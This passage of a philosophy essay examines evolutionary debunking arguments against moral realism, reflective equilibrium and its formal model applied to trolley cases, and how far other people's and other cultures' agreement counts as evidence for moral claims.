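That is a good answer to the claim that we are *probably* wrong. It is a weaker answer to someone who asks why our starting points are better than those of a species that values cruelty, since its members could defend themselves with the same argument. Chappell accepts that we were lucky to get the minds we have. He adds that a person who narrowly escaped brainwashing as a child was also lucky, and that this luck gives them no reason to distrust their mind.

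Katia Vavova takes this point further by asking what Street's argument allows us to assume. If we may keep some moral beliefs, we can compare what selection favours with what we think is right, and we will find some errors and a good deal of agreement. But if we must set every moral belief aside, we have no idea what morality requires, so we can't tell whether selection led us away from it. If the one basic duty were to have as many descendants as possible, selection would have led us well towards moral truth, and we find such a duty absurd only because we have moral beliefs.

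The debunker may answer that we must show that our moral beliefs are reliable without relying on those beliefs. Vavova replies, much as Irikefe did to the calibration objection, that perception and memory would fail this standard too. This reply seems right as far as it goes, because we can lack an independent reason to trust a way of forming beliefs without having a reason to think it mistaken.

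A critic could say that we don't need to know the temperature to distrust a thermometer whose needle has rusted in place. But we distrust it because we know that temperatures change, so a fixed needle will sooner or later be wrong. In a room that always stayed at 20 degrees, a needle stuck at 20 would always be right. Most realists think fundamental moral truths are like the temperature of that room, in that they could not have been different.

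### Whether our moral beliefs could easily have been false

Justin Clarke-Doane makes this the basis of a reply to debunking. As Schechter describes his view, a realist who wants to explain our reliability has to show only two things about our moral beliefs:

- They are *sensitive*, which roughly means that if a belief had been false, we would not have held it.
- They are *safe*, which roughly means that we could not easily have held a false belief on the matter.

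Sensitivity is easy to show if fundamental moral truths are necessary. A necessary truth cannot be false, and on the standard logic of "if" statements, any claim about what would follow from an impossibility is trivially true. Safety requires that the moral truths could not easily have been different, which necessity guarantees, and that we could not easily have had different beliefs. The evolutionary story helps the realist meet this second condition, because the more strongly selection pushed humans towards believing that they should care for their children, the harder it is to see how they could have believed anything else.

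This works less well for beliefs that vary. Schechter mentions that many past and present societies have held false moral beliefs, so we can easily imagine having held some ourselves. Imagined species raise a similar doubt, though they may be too remote to show that *we* could easily have gone wrong.

The larger problem is that a belief can be safe only if it is true. The needle stuck at 20 can't easily go wrong in a room that is always at 20 degrees, but it is always wrong in a room that is always at 15. Clarke-Doane's conditions show that our moral beliefs, *if* they are true, could not easily have been false, but they don't show whether those beliefs are true.

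Schechter thinks something therefore remains unexplained. If a coin lands heads a hundred times in a row, we want to know why, although any other sequence was just as unlikely. He thinks a match between our moral beliefs and the moral facts is similarly striking if those facts cause nothing. We could explain separately why we hold our beliefs and why the moral truths are as they are, then point out that the two coincide, but he thinks this wouldn't really explain the match. Clarke-Doane would ask what else there is to explain, once we know that neither the truths nor the beliefs could easily have been different.

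The dispute matters outside ethics because mathematics faces the same problem. Many philosophers believe that numbers exist outside space and time and cause nothing. If so, it is hard to explain how our beliefs about numbers come to match the facts. Joyce thought that arithmetic was safe from debunking, because believing that 1 + 1 = 2 could have helped our ancestors only if it was true. Someone who saw one lion go behind a bush, and then another, and concluded that there were none there would probably have been killed.

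Clarke-Doane replies that this example doesn't need numbers. The relevant fact is that if one lion is behind the bush, and a different lion is too, and nothing else is, then there are two lions there. We can state that fact in terms of only lions, bushes and logic. The ancestor would have had the same reason to run away even if numbers didn't exist. So if realists can't defend moral beliefs because moral facts played no part in selection, they may be unable to defend mathematical beliefs for the same reason.

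Some people will take this as proof that the debunking argument goes too far, since almost nobody is willing to suspend judgement about arithmetic. Others will become less realist about numbers. The comparison is also limited, because physicists and engineers use mathematics to make predictions that can fail. This gives them a reason to accept mathematics, and there is no obvious equivalent in ethics. Mathematicians also agree about far more than moral philosophers do.

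### Debunking some judgements and keeping others

Even someone who rejects the general argument can use evolution to help decide which moral judgements to trust. In 2012, Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer proposed a test that draws on Sidgwick's conditions about reflection and agreement, and adds that there must be no plausible explanation of the judgement as the product of evolution or some other process that operates regardless of whether the judgement is true.

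De Lazari-Radek and Singer argue that partiality to relatives and egoism both fail the new condition, because selection would have favoured them whether or not they were correct. But they think universal benevolence passes. This is Sidgwick's principle that each person's good matters as much as anyone else's. People who made sacrifices for distant strangers would tend to leave fewer descendants, so selection would not have favoured the principle directly. In their view, we grasp it through reason, which evolved because it was useful in other ways but also allows us to do advanced mathematics.

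Street's answer to claims of this kind is that a highly specialised ability is unlikely to appear by accident. Nobody thinks that the human eye is a side effect of selection for something unrelated, and she thinks that an ability to grasp independent moral truths would be just as specialised. Her answer is weaker against de Lazari-Radek and Singer than against some other realists, because those two appeal to a general ability to reason, which plainly has uses that selection never favoured. But it is doubtful that reasoning alone leads to benevolence, since an egoist can care only about their own good without contradiction.

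Critics, including Guy Kahane, object that the evolutionary explanation applies to benevolence too. Selection gave us concern for our children and companions, and people then extended it by dropping the restriction to those close to them. If the original concern is suspect, so is the extended version. De Lazari-Radek and Singer can reply that reason removed an arbitrary restriction, but this assumes that the restriction was arbitrary, which someone who believes in special duties to family denies.

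Benevolence also requires some account of what is good for people, and almost every account includes freedom from pain. The judgement that pain is bad has an especially obvious evolutionary explanation. Street observes that a creature that enjoyed breaking its bones would have left few descendants. If an evolutionary explanation discredits partiality, it should discredit that judgement too, and then nobody knows what benevolent people should aim for. To avoid this, de Lazari-Radek and Singer need some other way of knowing that pain is bad, such as the direct experience of it.

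It would also be a mistake to trust a judgement merely because evolution doesn't explain it. For example, selection would not have favoured the judgement that the colour purple is a reason to scream at things, which is one of Street's examples of a judgement that nobody makes.

*Applications in Metaethics* suggests dividing our judgements into groups. Evolution may have misled us into thinking incest is wrong in itself. It may have led us to the truth about pain, for the reasons that third-factor replies give. And our judgements about which facts make others true may come from a general ability we also use outside ethics. This approach is more promising than a single verdict on all our judgements, but the division depends on moral opinions, since someone who thinks incest *is* wrong in itself would put that judgement in a different group.

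In *Evolutionary Debunking and the Folk/Theoretical Distinction*, Scarfone (2024) compares separating everyday moral judgements from theoretical ones with the natural sciences, which commonly make the same separation. Untrained people often expect an object dropped from a moving train to fall straight down, and nobody rejects physics because of that. But physicists correct such expectations by observation, so the comparison favours theoretical ethics only if moral theorists have something better to rely on than the everyday judgements they began with.

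A modest use of the filter changes how much a judgement's strength and popularity count in its favour. Most people feel sure that parents owe more to their own children than to other people's. Selection would have made us feel this whether or not it was true, so the feeling alone adds little support. We can then look for other reasons. A young child depends on particular adults, and when someone takes on a child's care, others reasonably leave it to them. These reasons apply equally to adoptive parents, who share no recent ancestry with the child. They support a duty to children in one's care, which is not quite what we would expect from selection for helping relatives. The argument still relies on the judgement that dependence matters, which evolution could probably explain too.

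### How constructivism escapes, and what it gives up

Street's solution is to make truths about value depend on what we value. She thinks nothing had value until living things began to value it, whereas realists think some things were valuable already and hope that evolution helped us notice them. Evolution gave us a large, untidy set of evaluative attitudes, and on her constructivist view, what a person has reason to do depends on which of their judgements would survive scrutiny in light of all the others. If she is right, it is no coincidence that selection led us to the true belief that broken bones are bad, since they are bad because we evolved to mind them and this attitude survives reflection.

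People can still make moral mistakes on this view. Someone who thinks that outsiders deserve worse treatment may hold other values that, together with the facts, count against that judgement. If they would reject the judgement after full reflection, it was false even while they sincerely believed it.

The escape works best for judgements about one's own reasons. *Applications in Metaethics* notes that, for Street, other people's reasons depend on *their* attitudes, and my evolutionary history doesn't guarantee that I will be right about those reasons. I could find out what they value and apply constructivism to it, but then I need to know that constructivism is true. If my grounds for believing it include evaluative judgements, evolution may have distorted those too. Street answers that constructivism follows from the standpoint of anyone who makes evaluative judgements, whatever those judgements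 are. *Applications in Metaethics* doubts this, because her case relies on intuitions about, for instance, when pain gives someone a reason. *Three Problems for the Evolutionary Debunking Argument* likewise concludes that debunkers have to assume or establish in advance the conclusion they are arguing for.

Constructivism also gives up much of what attracted people to realism. The Humanist's *Does Evolution Undercut Moral Knowledge?*, a summary of a doctoral dissertation, lists among those attractions objectivity without relativism and a standpoint from which people can be genuinely mistaken. Street keeps such a standpoint but bases it on each person's own values. She imagines a Caligula who values torturing people above everything else, knows all the facts and has no conflicting values. On her view, he has conclusive reason to torture. We can condemn him and try to stop him, and our own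 values may give us every reason to do so, but we can't say that he has overlooked anything. Many people are surer that he has overlooked something than they are of any step in the argument against realism.

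## Adjusting judgements and principles until they fit

Evidence about wording, brains and evolution can give someone reasons to doubt particular moral judgements, but it doesn't supply the principles they would need for new cases. Most moral philosophers look for those principles by a method called reflective equilibrium. They propose a principle that would explain many of their judgements, look for judgements that conflict with it, and then change either the principle or the judgements. They repeat these steps to try to bring their principles and judgements into agreement, a state also called reflective equilibrium.

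### Goodman's rules and Rawls's principles

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman described the procedure in the 1950s. Beisbart and Brun (2024) explain in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?* that he wanted to know what justifies rules of inference, and was not writing about ethics. Suppose someone accepts the rule that if all dogs have a feature, anything with that feature is a dog. All dogs are mammals, and so is their cat, so the rule implies that the cat is a dog. They refuse to believe this, so they amend the rule. At the roulette table, the same person feels that red must be due after ten blacks. But they are unwilling to give up the principle that earlier spins don't affect later ones, so they reject the inference. Goodman admitted that it is circular to test rules against inferences and inferences against rules, but he thought the circle was virtuous.

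John Rawls named the procedure reflective equilibrium in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and used it to defend principles for a just society. He started from convictions he treated as fixed points but left open to revision, such as that racial discrimination and religious intolerance are unjust. He also asked which principles people would choose if they didn't know what place they would have in society. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, whether an inquirer should rely on a device like this depends on how well it fits their considered judgements. So if the imaginary choice led to principles that permitted slavery, the inquirer could reject the device and go on condemning slavery.

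### Narrow and wide equilibrium

Someone reaches a *narrow* equilibrium by fitting principles to the judgements they already have and correcting only minor irregularities. A man who dislikes foreigners could do this and end up with the same dislike, plus a set of principles that fit it. Neither Rawls nor the philosopher Norman Daniels, who did most to develop the method after him, thought this was enough.

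To reach a *wide* equilibrium, an inquirer must also consider rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant background theories, such as theories of how economies work or what makes someone the same person over time. The inquirer may give up any judgement, including the ones they were surest of. Michael DePaul points out that this allows for something like a religious conversion, in which someone reads Marx or Nietzsche and comes to hold moral beliefs that have little connection with their old ones.

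Psychological evidence can serve as a background theory in wide reflective equilibrium. For example, someone who learns that the order of cases affects people's verdicts has a reason to hold their own verdict about flipping the switch in the trolley problem less firmly. They can also ask whether Peter Singer's evolutionary explanation of our horror at killing by hand is plausible, and what it implies for their other beliefs.

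Nobody can consider every possible principle and every argument about it. Rawls compared his own theory with a few familiar rivals, which he said brought him closer to that ideal without reaching it.

Singer complains that a method that can absorb every criticism of it is "close to vacuous". T. M. Scanlon, who defends the method, concedes most of this. He replies that it still forbids inquirers from declaring in advance that some class of judgements is justified, and from excluding any class of considered judgements. Sinhababu's proposal to start only from the experience of pleasure and pain would break the second rule. But an inquirer could still weigh Sinhababu's argument as a background theory and might end up agreeing with him.

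Background theories can also give a false impression of support. Suppose a woman is convinced that nobody should be very badly off, and wants to defend this as a principle of justice. She cites two theories. One is that nobody should be badly off except through their own free choice, and the other is that nobody ever chooses freely. Together they imply her principle. But if she believes that nobody chooses freely only because she can't accept that anyone should be very badly off, the theories give her original conviction no additional support.

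Daniels therefore requires background theories to have some support independent of the judgements they help to test. The same requirement applies to the argument about personal force. Someone who thinks the use of muscle is morally irrelevant only because they are a utilitarian can't use its irrelevance as further evidence for utilitarianism.

DePaul thinks the requirement is unnecessary, because a person who invents background beliefs to suit their moral judgements isn't following the method. But people can reason in a circle without noticing. Daniels also worried that some principles fit a person's judgements by accident, as a scientific generalisation can fit the observations made so far without being a law. Testing principles against more cases would expose some of these accidental fits, and a connection with an independent theory would give a further reason to trust the principles that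 remain.

A background theory that meets the requirement is still a much weaker check than a second thermometer, because the same upbringing or evolutionary history may also have shaped the judgements it is based on.

### A formal model

These descriptions don't specify how well principles have to fit, or when an inquirer should give up a judgement rather than change the principle. In *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021) answer both questions with a model simple enough to run on a computer.

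The model starts with a fixed list of *N* sentences about some topic and the negation of each, along with the logical relations between them. The inquirer's *commitments* are the sentences they accept. They can't accept both a sentence and its negation, but their commitments may contain less obvious contradictions. A *theory* is a consistent set of sentences from the list, which serve as its principles. Its *content* is everything that follows from those principles, including the principles themselves.

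Three measures determine how good a combination of commitments and theory is. *Account* measures how well the theory's content matches the commitments. *Faithfulness* measures how far the current commitments preserve the ones the inquirer started with. Both compare two sets of sentences and add up penalties:

| For each sentence and its negation | Penalty for account | Penalty for faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
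| The sets agree, or both are silent | 0 | 0 |
| Only the second set takes a position | 0.3 | 0 |
| Only the first set takes a position | 1 | 1 |
| The sets contradict each other | 1 | 1 |

For account, the first set is the commitments and the second is the theory's content. For faithfulness, the first is the initial commitments and the second is the current ones. An inquirer can therefore add new commitments without becoming less faithful to the old ones. If *D* is the total penalty, each measure equals

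1 − (*D*/*N*)²

Because of the square, the first mismatch lowers the measure only a little, and later ones lower it more. With four sentences, one full penalty lowers the measure by 1/16, and a second lowers it by another 3/16.

*Systematicity* rewards theories that get a lot of content out of few principles. For a theory with *p* principles and *c* sentences in its content, it equals

1 − ((*p* − 1)/*c*)²

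A theory with no principles scores 0. The overall score, *Z*, is a weighted sum:

*Z* = αA × account + αS × systematicity + αF × faithfulness

The three weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. The inquirer then goes through these steps, starting from the initial commitments and any theory at all:

1. Hold the commitments fixed and choose the theory that gives the highest *Z*.
2. Hold that theory fixed and choose the commitments that give the highest *Z*.
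3. Repeat both steps until neither changes anything.

If the current theory or set of commitments ties for best, the inquirer keeps it. They settle other ties at random.

Beisbart and colleagues prove that *Z* never falls during this process, because at each step the inquirer picks the best available option, and making no change is always an option. They also prove that the process always ends. The inquirer changes something only when the change raises *Z*, so they can never return to a combination of commitments and theories they have left. There are finitely many combinations, so the changes must eventually stop.

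The process can end at a combination that isn't the best, because each step changes only the commitments or only the theory. In the model, a *full* equilibrium has the highest *Z* of any combination, and its commitments match the content of its theory exactly. Beisbart and colleagues ran the process from 500 random starting points on an example with seven sentences. It ended at a combination with the highest possible *Z* in 95% of runs, and three quarters of those combinations were full equilibria. When they varied the weights at random, the figures were 88% and 65%.

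### How the bystander's judgement is lost

Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, applies the model to four claims based on a 2008 article about the trolley problem by Judith Jarvis Thomson:

1. A judge must not frame an innocent person and have her executed to stop rioters from killing five hostages.
2. A bystander at the switch may divert the trolley so that one person dies instead of five.
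3. A bystander on the bridge must not push the man into the trolley's path to save five.
4. A person must let five people die if saving them requires killing someone else.

An inquirer begins by accepting the first three, which don't contradict each other. The general claim, number 4, implies that the judge must not frame anyone and that the bystander must not push the man. It also implies that the bystander must not divert the trolley, so anyone who thinks the bystander may divert it has to reject the general claim.

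Freivogel gives account a weight of 0.55, systematicity 0.35 and faithfulness 0.10. In the first step, the inquirer looks for the best theory for their three judgements. If they choose the general claim as their only principle, its content contradicts one of their judgements (a penalty of 1) and includes one claim they have no view on yet, the principle itself (a penalty of 0.3). Account is then 1 − (1.3/4)², or about 0.894. Systematicity and faithfulness are both 1, so *Z* is about 0.942. Adopting their three judgements as three principles would raise account to 0.994 but lower systematicity to 0.75, and *Z* would be only about 0.909, so they choose the single principle.

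In the second step, the inquirer adjusts their commitments to fit it. They accept the general claim and decide that diverting the trolley is wrong. The fit is now perfect and *Z* rises to 0.99375. Neither step can improve on this, so the process ends.

This table compares the end state with two alternatives. In one, the inquirer keeps all three judgements as separate principles and rejects the general claim, as the judgement about the switch requires. In the other, they accept the general claim as their principle but still believe that the bystander may divert the trolley, and tolerate the contradiction.

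| State | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | *Z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One principle, judgement about the switch reversed | 1 | 1 | 0.9375 | 0.99375 |
| Three principles, all judgements kept | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.9125 |
| One principle, contradiction tolerated | 0.9375 | 1 | 1 | 0.9656 |

By keeping three principles, the inquirer loses 0.25 in systematicity and gains 0.0625 in faithfulness. So the three principles beat the end state only if faithfulness weighs more than four times as much as systematicity (0.0625 αF > 0.25 αS). They beat the contradictory state as well only if account also weighs more than four times as much as systematicity. Weights of 0.55 for account, 0.08 for systematicity and 0.37 for faithfulness meet both conditions. The three principles then score 0.980, compared with 0.977 for giving up the judgement about the switch.

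The logic of the four claims therefore doesn't settle whether the bystander may divert the trolley. An inquirer who gives great weight to having a single principle will say no, while one who gives much more weight to keeping their original judgements will say yes. Beisbart and colleagues leave open whether these weights are part of the method, depend on the topic, or are up to each inquirer.

In the basic model, every judgement also counts equally. Experiments have found that verdicts about the switch are less stable than verdicts about pushing someone, so a sensible inquirer might give up the first more readily. But the faithfulness measure doesn't distinguish between them. Beisbart and colleagues say it would be easy to add weights for individual commitments.

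The measure of systematicity gives the maximum score to any theory with exactly one principle, however little follows from it. Suppose the inquirer drops their judgements about both trolley cases, keeps only the one about the judge, and makes it their whole theory. With Freivogel's weights they score 0.975, well above the 0.9125 they would get for keeping all three judgements. Few people would regard this as better moral reasoning. *Z* is useful for seeing how the goals of the method conflict, but it doesn't measure how good a moral view is.

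### Whether the method is too conservative

Singer objected in 1974 that reflective equilibrium gives too much authority to what people already think. Rawls had compared moral theory to the study of grammar. A linguist describing a language can ignore slips of the tongue, but can't conclude that all its speakers speak it wrongly. If moral philosophers worked the same way, they could discard a judgement only as a kind of slip. Richard Brandt later complained that the method seemed to be "no more than a re-shuffling of one's initial prejudices".

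Beisbart and Brun answer Singer by dropping the comparison with grammar, since they don't use the method to describe anyone's moral sense. Against Brandt, they argue that inquirers have reasons to revise even consistent judgements, because they also want a theory that is simple, wide in scope and in line with their background theories. The trolley example supports them, because the inquirer gave up one of the three starting judgements even though those judgements were consistent.

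They also think that an inquirer needs some loyalty to the starting judgements. Without it, the inquirer could pick any theory and accept whatever followed. A theory implying that promises have no moral force at all would be hard to see as a theory of promises. This is a good reason to stay on the subject, but not to keep as many judgements as possible. The faithfulness measure penalises every dropped judgement, whether or not dropping it changes the subject.

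Freivogel's simulations give a rough idea of how much revision the procedure can produce. He generated 30 sets of logical relations among seven sentences. For each, he ran the process from all 2,186 possible sets of initial commitments that didn't include both a sentence and its negation. In a typical case, 870 of these starting points led to a full equilibrium, with only 22 different sets of final commitments among them. That is far fewer than we would expect if the method only tidied up what people already believed.

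That is a fair reply to Brandt, but several features of the simulations weaken it. In a typical case, about 60% of the starting points never led to a full equilibrium, and the count leaves them out. Some of the narrowing is also automatic, because the final commitments have to match the content of a theory exactly and many sets of sentences don't match any. And Freivogel settled on a weight of only 0.10 for faithfulness by searching for weights that would make full equilibria common. Freivogel and Cacean (2024) later tested the same model and three variants in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*. They could draw no general conclusion about performance, because the results depended so heavily on the weights and the number of sentences.

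The trolley example shows how much the weights matter. If account keeps its weight of 0.55 but systematicity gets 0.20 and faithfulness 0.25, the best state is still the one in which the inquirer gives up the judgement about the switch, with a score of 0.984, but the process doesn't lead there. In the first step, the three separate principles now score slightly higher than the single one (0.947 against 0.942), so the inquirer adopts them, rejects the general claim and stops at 0.950. To do better, they would have to change their theory and their commitments together, but the rules allow them to change only one at a time.

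So an inquirer can use the procedure conservatively, perhaps without meaning to, even though it isn't conservative by nature. If people may choose their own weights, someone attached to their prejudices can give faithfulness a high weight and keep most of them. To give up those prejudices, they would then need a background theory that conflicts with them or an argument that the weights are badly set, and the formal model doesn't include such an argument.

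Revision also doesn't lead toward any particular beliefs. In each of Freivogel's 30 examples, every one of the seven sentences appeared in some full equilibrium, and so did its negation. Even an inquirer who has changed their mind about nearly everything may have exchanged true beliefs for false ones. Whether inquirers who start from different judgements at least move closer together is a separate question.

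### Coherent error

In 2010, Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath pressed this worry by imagining someone whose considered judgement is that morality sometimes requires killing people at random. He may be calm, well informed and confident, with nothing to gain from his judgement. It would fail the condition Rawls set in 1951, that competent judges elsewhere agree, but it can meet the later and more usual conditions, which require only that someone has the ability, opportunity and desire to judge well.

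This man does very well in the formal model. If his one initial commitment is that he must sometimes kill at random, and he makes it his only principle, then account, systematicity and faithfulness all equal 1, so *Z* is 1 whatever the weights are. That is higher than the trolley inquirer's 0.994. The flaw in the systematicity measure doesn't explain his score, because he could do equally well with a richer theory. He might believe, for example, that chance should rule human affairs, and derive from this a dozen other judgements he also holds.

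Defenders of the method reply that the example leaves out most of what the method requires. In a wide equilibrium, the man has to consider every relevant argument against his view. He must say why chance should have this authority, whether it could choose his own daughter, and what he thinks his victims are owed. Most people would give up the judgement long before answering these questions. But Kelly and McGrath can suppose that he has heard all the arguments and remains unmoved. He would be very strange, but he wouldn't be contradicting himself.

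The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports another reply, which compares the random killer to a scientist with an unshakeable belief in creationism. If such a scientist followed every procedure and still reached absurd conclusions, few people would blame the scientific method. The comparison is weaker than it seems, because a creationist has to keep explaining away fossils and the ages of rocks, and other scientists can point to failed predictions. The random killer's theory predicts nothing observable, except perhaps how other people will judge him.

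Beisbart and Brun think critics are asking for too much. An account of justification describes what people may reasonably believe given what they have to go on. Expecting any such account to turn arbitrary starting points into sensible results is what they call "epistemic alchemy". They add that some bad starting points won't lead to an equilibrium, and that background theories can correct others. For instance, a gambler who accepts probability theory has to stop believing that red is due.

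It is harder to find a theory that would do the same for the random killer. If he learned that he had picked up the judgement in a violent cult, he might distrust it. But facts about pain and grief don't contradict his view unless he believes that they count against killing, and he may think that they matter less than chance does. The gambler's mistake conflicts with something else the gambler accepts, whereas Kelly and McGrath's example removes any such conflict.

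Beisbart and Brun's best answer is that coherence alone was not meant to be enough. Following Goodman and Israel Scheffler, they hold that coherence can make beliefs more credible only if they already have some credibility. Suppose a police line-up has ten equally likely suspects, and two witnesses pick the same one without consulting each other. If each witness has a 30% chance of being right, and is otherwise equally likely to pick any of the others, their agreement raises the probability that they have the right suspect from 10% to about 62%. If each is only guessing, with a 10% chance of being right, the probability stays at 10%.

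So some of the commitments in an equilibrium must be credible for reasons other than their fit with the rest. Beisbart and Brun think it plausible that normal people can tell reasonably well which of their commitments are credible in this way. They rightly point out that anyone who isn't a sceptic has to assume something like this, but in ethics Street attacks this very assumption with her evolutionary argument. We can say that the random killer's judgement has no credibility of its own while our judgement against him has plenty, but we have to rely on our moral judgements to say so.

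The trolley example shows why coherence can't establish truth. The inquirer who gives up the judgement about the switch and the inquirer who keeps it can both reach an account score of 1, meaning that their theories fit their commitments perfectly. But they disagree about whether the bystander may divert the trolley, so if there is a truth about the matter, at least one of them is wrong. Since the fit is equally good in both cases, we can't use it to determine who is wrong.

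Systematicity breaks the tie in favour of the single principle. Greater systematicity is evidence of truth only if moral truth tends to be simple. W. D. Ross thought that there were several basic duties and no formula for ranking them. If he was right, a preference for fewer principles leads inquirers away from the truth. Systematicity also does not always break the tie. In one of Beisbart and colleagues' examples with seven sentences, two incompatible states share the highest possible score, about 0.992, and a random choice determines which one the inquirer reaches.

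Beisbart and Brun accept that reflective equilibrium may not lead reliably to truth. They recommend it as a way to understand a subject through a theory, and point out that superseded scientific theories still give some understanding of the world. This is a reasonable aim for much of moral philosophy, but it won't satisfy someone who wants to know whether to push a man off a footbridge. Folke Tersman, who also defends the method, treats it as a way of finding moral truths, so he needs some reason to think that people's starting judgements are more reliable than guesses.

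Constructivists such as Street can avoid the problem by denying that a person's completed equilibrium can differ from the truth about that person's own reasons. On that view, Kelly and McGrath's man, like Street's Caligula, has reason to do what he thinks he should.

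## Counting other people's agreement as evidence

An inquirer whose judgements and principles fit together can then compare them with other people's views. Kelly and McGrath's random killer would find that almost nobody agreed with him, but a slave-owner who asked only other slave-owners would have found plenty of agreement. Agreement supports a moral claim only if the people who agree are better than chance at judging such claims, and the support is much weaker if their errors share a cause.

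### How much a thousand people are worth

The first condition matters because adding people magnifies whatever tendency they have to be right or wrong. Suppose 101 people answer a yes-or-no question without influencing each other, and we go with the majority. The majority will be right about 98% of the time if each person has a 60% chance of being right, but about 2% of the time if each has a 40% chance. The Marquis de Condorcet published the theorem behind these figures in 1785. Street's evolutionary argument challenges the assumption that we are better than chance, so we can't answer it by counting how many people agree.

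To see why the causes of error matter, suppose that many people estimate how bad an act is on a numerical scale. Part of each person's error is peculiar to them, and part is common to everyone, perhaps because of a shared upbringing or evolutionary history. When we average the estimates, the individual parts tend to cancel out but the common part remains. If *r* is the correlation between any two people's errors, then *n* people are worth as much as this number of people with unrelated errors:

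*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

The formula comes from the variance of an average. If each person's error has variance *v*, the average of *n* estimates has an error variance of *v*(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. The average of *m* estimates with unrelated errors has an error variance of *v*/*m*. Setting these equal and solving for *m* gives the formula.

| Correlation between errors | 10 people count for | 1,000 people count for | 2,000 people count for | Upper limit |
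|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 | 2,000 | None |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 91.0 | 95.3 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.91 | 9.96 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2 |

If people's errors have a correlation of 0.1, a thousand people count for about ten independent judges, and a second thousand adds only about 0.04 more. One equally good judge whose errors are unrelated to everyone else's adds 1. To get that benefit, we have to give the newcomer's estimate a tenth of the weight we give the thousand people's combined estimate, not a thousandth. An alien would be a valuable witness for this reason.

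Nobody knows what *r* is for moral judgement, so these figures only illustrate how a shared cause limits the evidence that many people's agreement provides. It is also hard to see how anyone could measure *r*, because we would need to know the right answers already to find people's moral errors. A survey can measure only how often people's verdicts match, and they will match whether everyone is right or everyone makes the same mistake.

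We can still look for causes that would have produced agreement whether or not the claim was true. Hassan (2019), in *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*, describes several. A gifted speaker can win people over with a bad argument, and audiences concede more to speakers they find attractive. People are also reluctant to contradict a majority. In an experiment from the 1930s, people in a dark room watched a spot of light that appeared to move. They perceived very different movements at first, but their judgements converged when they had to describe them to a group, though nobody had a better view of the light than before. When one people occupies another's land, the occupied may lose the means to maintain their own moral traditions, so later agreement partly reflects who had more power.

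### Norms in most societies

We can rule out some of these causes by comparing societies that have had little contact with each other. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, collected 3,460 paragraphs about morality from anthropologists' reports on 60 societies around the world. They looked for seven kinds of cooperative behaviour and recorded whether people in each society considered them good or bad. In 961 of 962 observations, people considered the behaviour good. The exception came from the Chuuk of the Pacific, who admired open theft because it showed that the thief feared no one.

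In *Moral universals*, Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024) used a computer to extend the search to 256 societies. They listed words associated with each kind of behaviour, such as "clan" for family and "gallant" for heroism, and counted how often these words appeared in paragraphs about ethics. They used the counts to predict which values a human reader would have found.

| Behaviour considered good | 60 societies, human readers | The same 60, computer | 196 other societies, computer |
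|---|---|---|---|
| Helping family | 78% | 88% | 78% |
| Helping one's group | 73% | 95% | 88% |
| Returning favours and injuries | 72% | 88% | 69% |
| Bravery (the computer also counted generosity) | 53% | 92% | 78% |
| Respecting superiors | 58% | 92% | 81% |
| Dividing disputed goods fairly | 15% | 58% | 43% |
| Respecting property | 90% | 85% | 76% |

A low percentage doesn't mean that the other societies rejected the value, because many reports don't mention it. The program's figures are also unreliable. In the original 60 societies, it picked out 579 paragraphs as praising help for family, and 469 of these were mistakes. It also gives "helping your family is good" and "helping your family is bad" the same score. Alfano and colleagues argue that the program overcounts about equally in both sets of societies, so the values must be about equally common in both. Yet it found each of the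 seven values in a smaller share of the new societies, by 7 to 19 percentage points.

The human readers' results are better evidence, although their instructions made praise easy to find. Even a mention of "property rights" counted as approval. The seven categories are also very broad. Returning injuries includes revenge, and helping family includes favouring relatives over other people. Curry and colleagues note that societies differed over who could own what, including whether people could own each other. So two societies could both count as respecting property while disagreeing about slavery. Curry and colleagues also had the impression that societies ranked the values differently, with some putting revenge above group unity and others the reverse.

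Alfano and colleagues found several apparent exceptions. The !Kung of southern Africa did not value fighting, and their heroes were healers. Bedouin in Arabia were proud of stealing an enemy's cattle. The researchers think that in such cases one of the seven values is competing with another. This explanation is plausible for the cattle raids but less so for the !Kung.

Even if all seven values are universal, it matters why. Curry and colleagues think that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation that every human society faces. If so, people would have come to admire loyalty and bravery whether or not moral realism is true. The study makes it unlikely that local tradition alone produced these values, but it also suggests a cause that all 60 societies share. The societies may not be fully independent either, because neighbours borrow customs and some peoples have common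 ancestors. Curry and colleagues used a sample that reduces this problem, but they say it doesn't completely solve it. The anthropologists could be another common source of error, since almost all the reports are outsiders' descriptions, mostly in English.

A naturalist who thinks right acts are those that promote cooperation can reply that the shared cause led people towards the truth, but would still have to defend that view of what makes acts right.

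Some widespread moral attitudes look more like shared mistakes. In a comment published with the study, the psychologist Paul Bloom observes that no culture is morally indifferent to masturbation or homosexuality. He attributes much of sexual morality to disgust, which evolved for other purposes. If he is right, people all over the world have made similar errors for the same reason.

### The same dilemmas in many countries

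Surveys of moral dilemmas avoid the problem of broad categories, because everyone judges the same act. In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) asked 70,000 visitors to a website, in ten languages, about three trolley cases. These were the switch, the footbridge and a "loop" case, in which the side track curves back towards the five people. Diverting the trolley onto the side track will kill one person, whose body will stop the trolley before it reaches the five.

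On average across 42 countries, 81% of people would turn the trolley in the switch case, 72% would turn it in the loop case, and 51% would push the man off the footbridge. The order was the same in every country. According to *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, the sample in *Situational factors shape moral judgments in the trolley dilemma* (Bago, Hartanto and Tiong, 2022) covered 45 countries, and people in every one were more willing to sacrifice someone at the switch than on the footbridge.

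This agreement is about how the cases compare, not about what to do on the footbridge. If that question has one right answer, about half of the website's visitors got it wrong. A person picked at random from these countries would be right about as often as a coin toss, so adding up many people's verdicts would not help us find the right answer.

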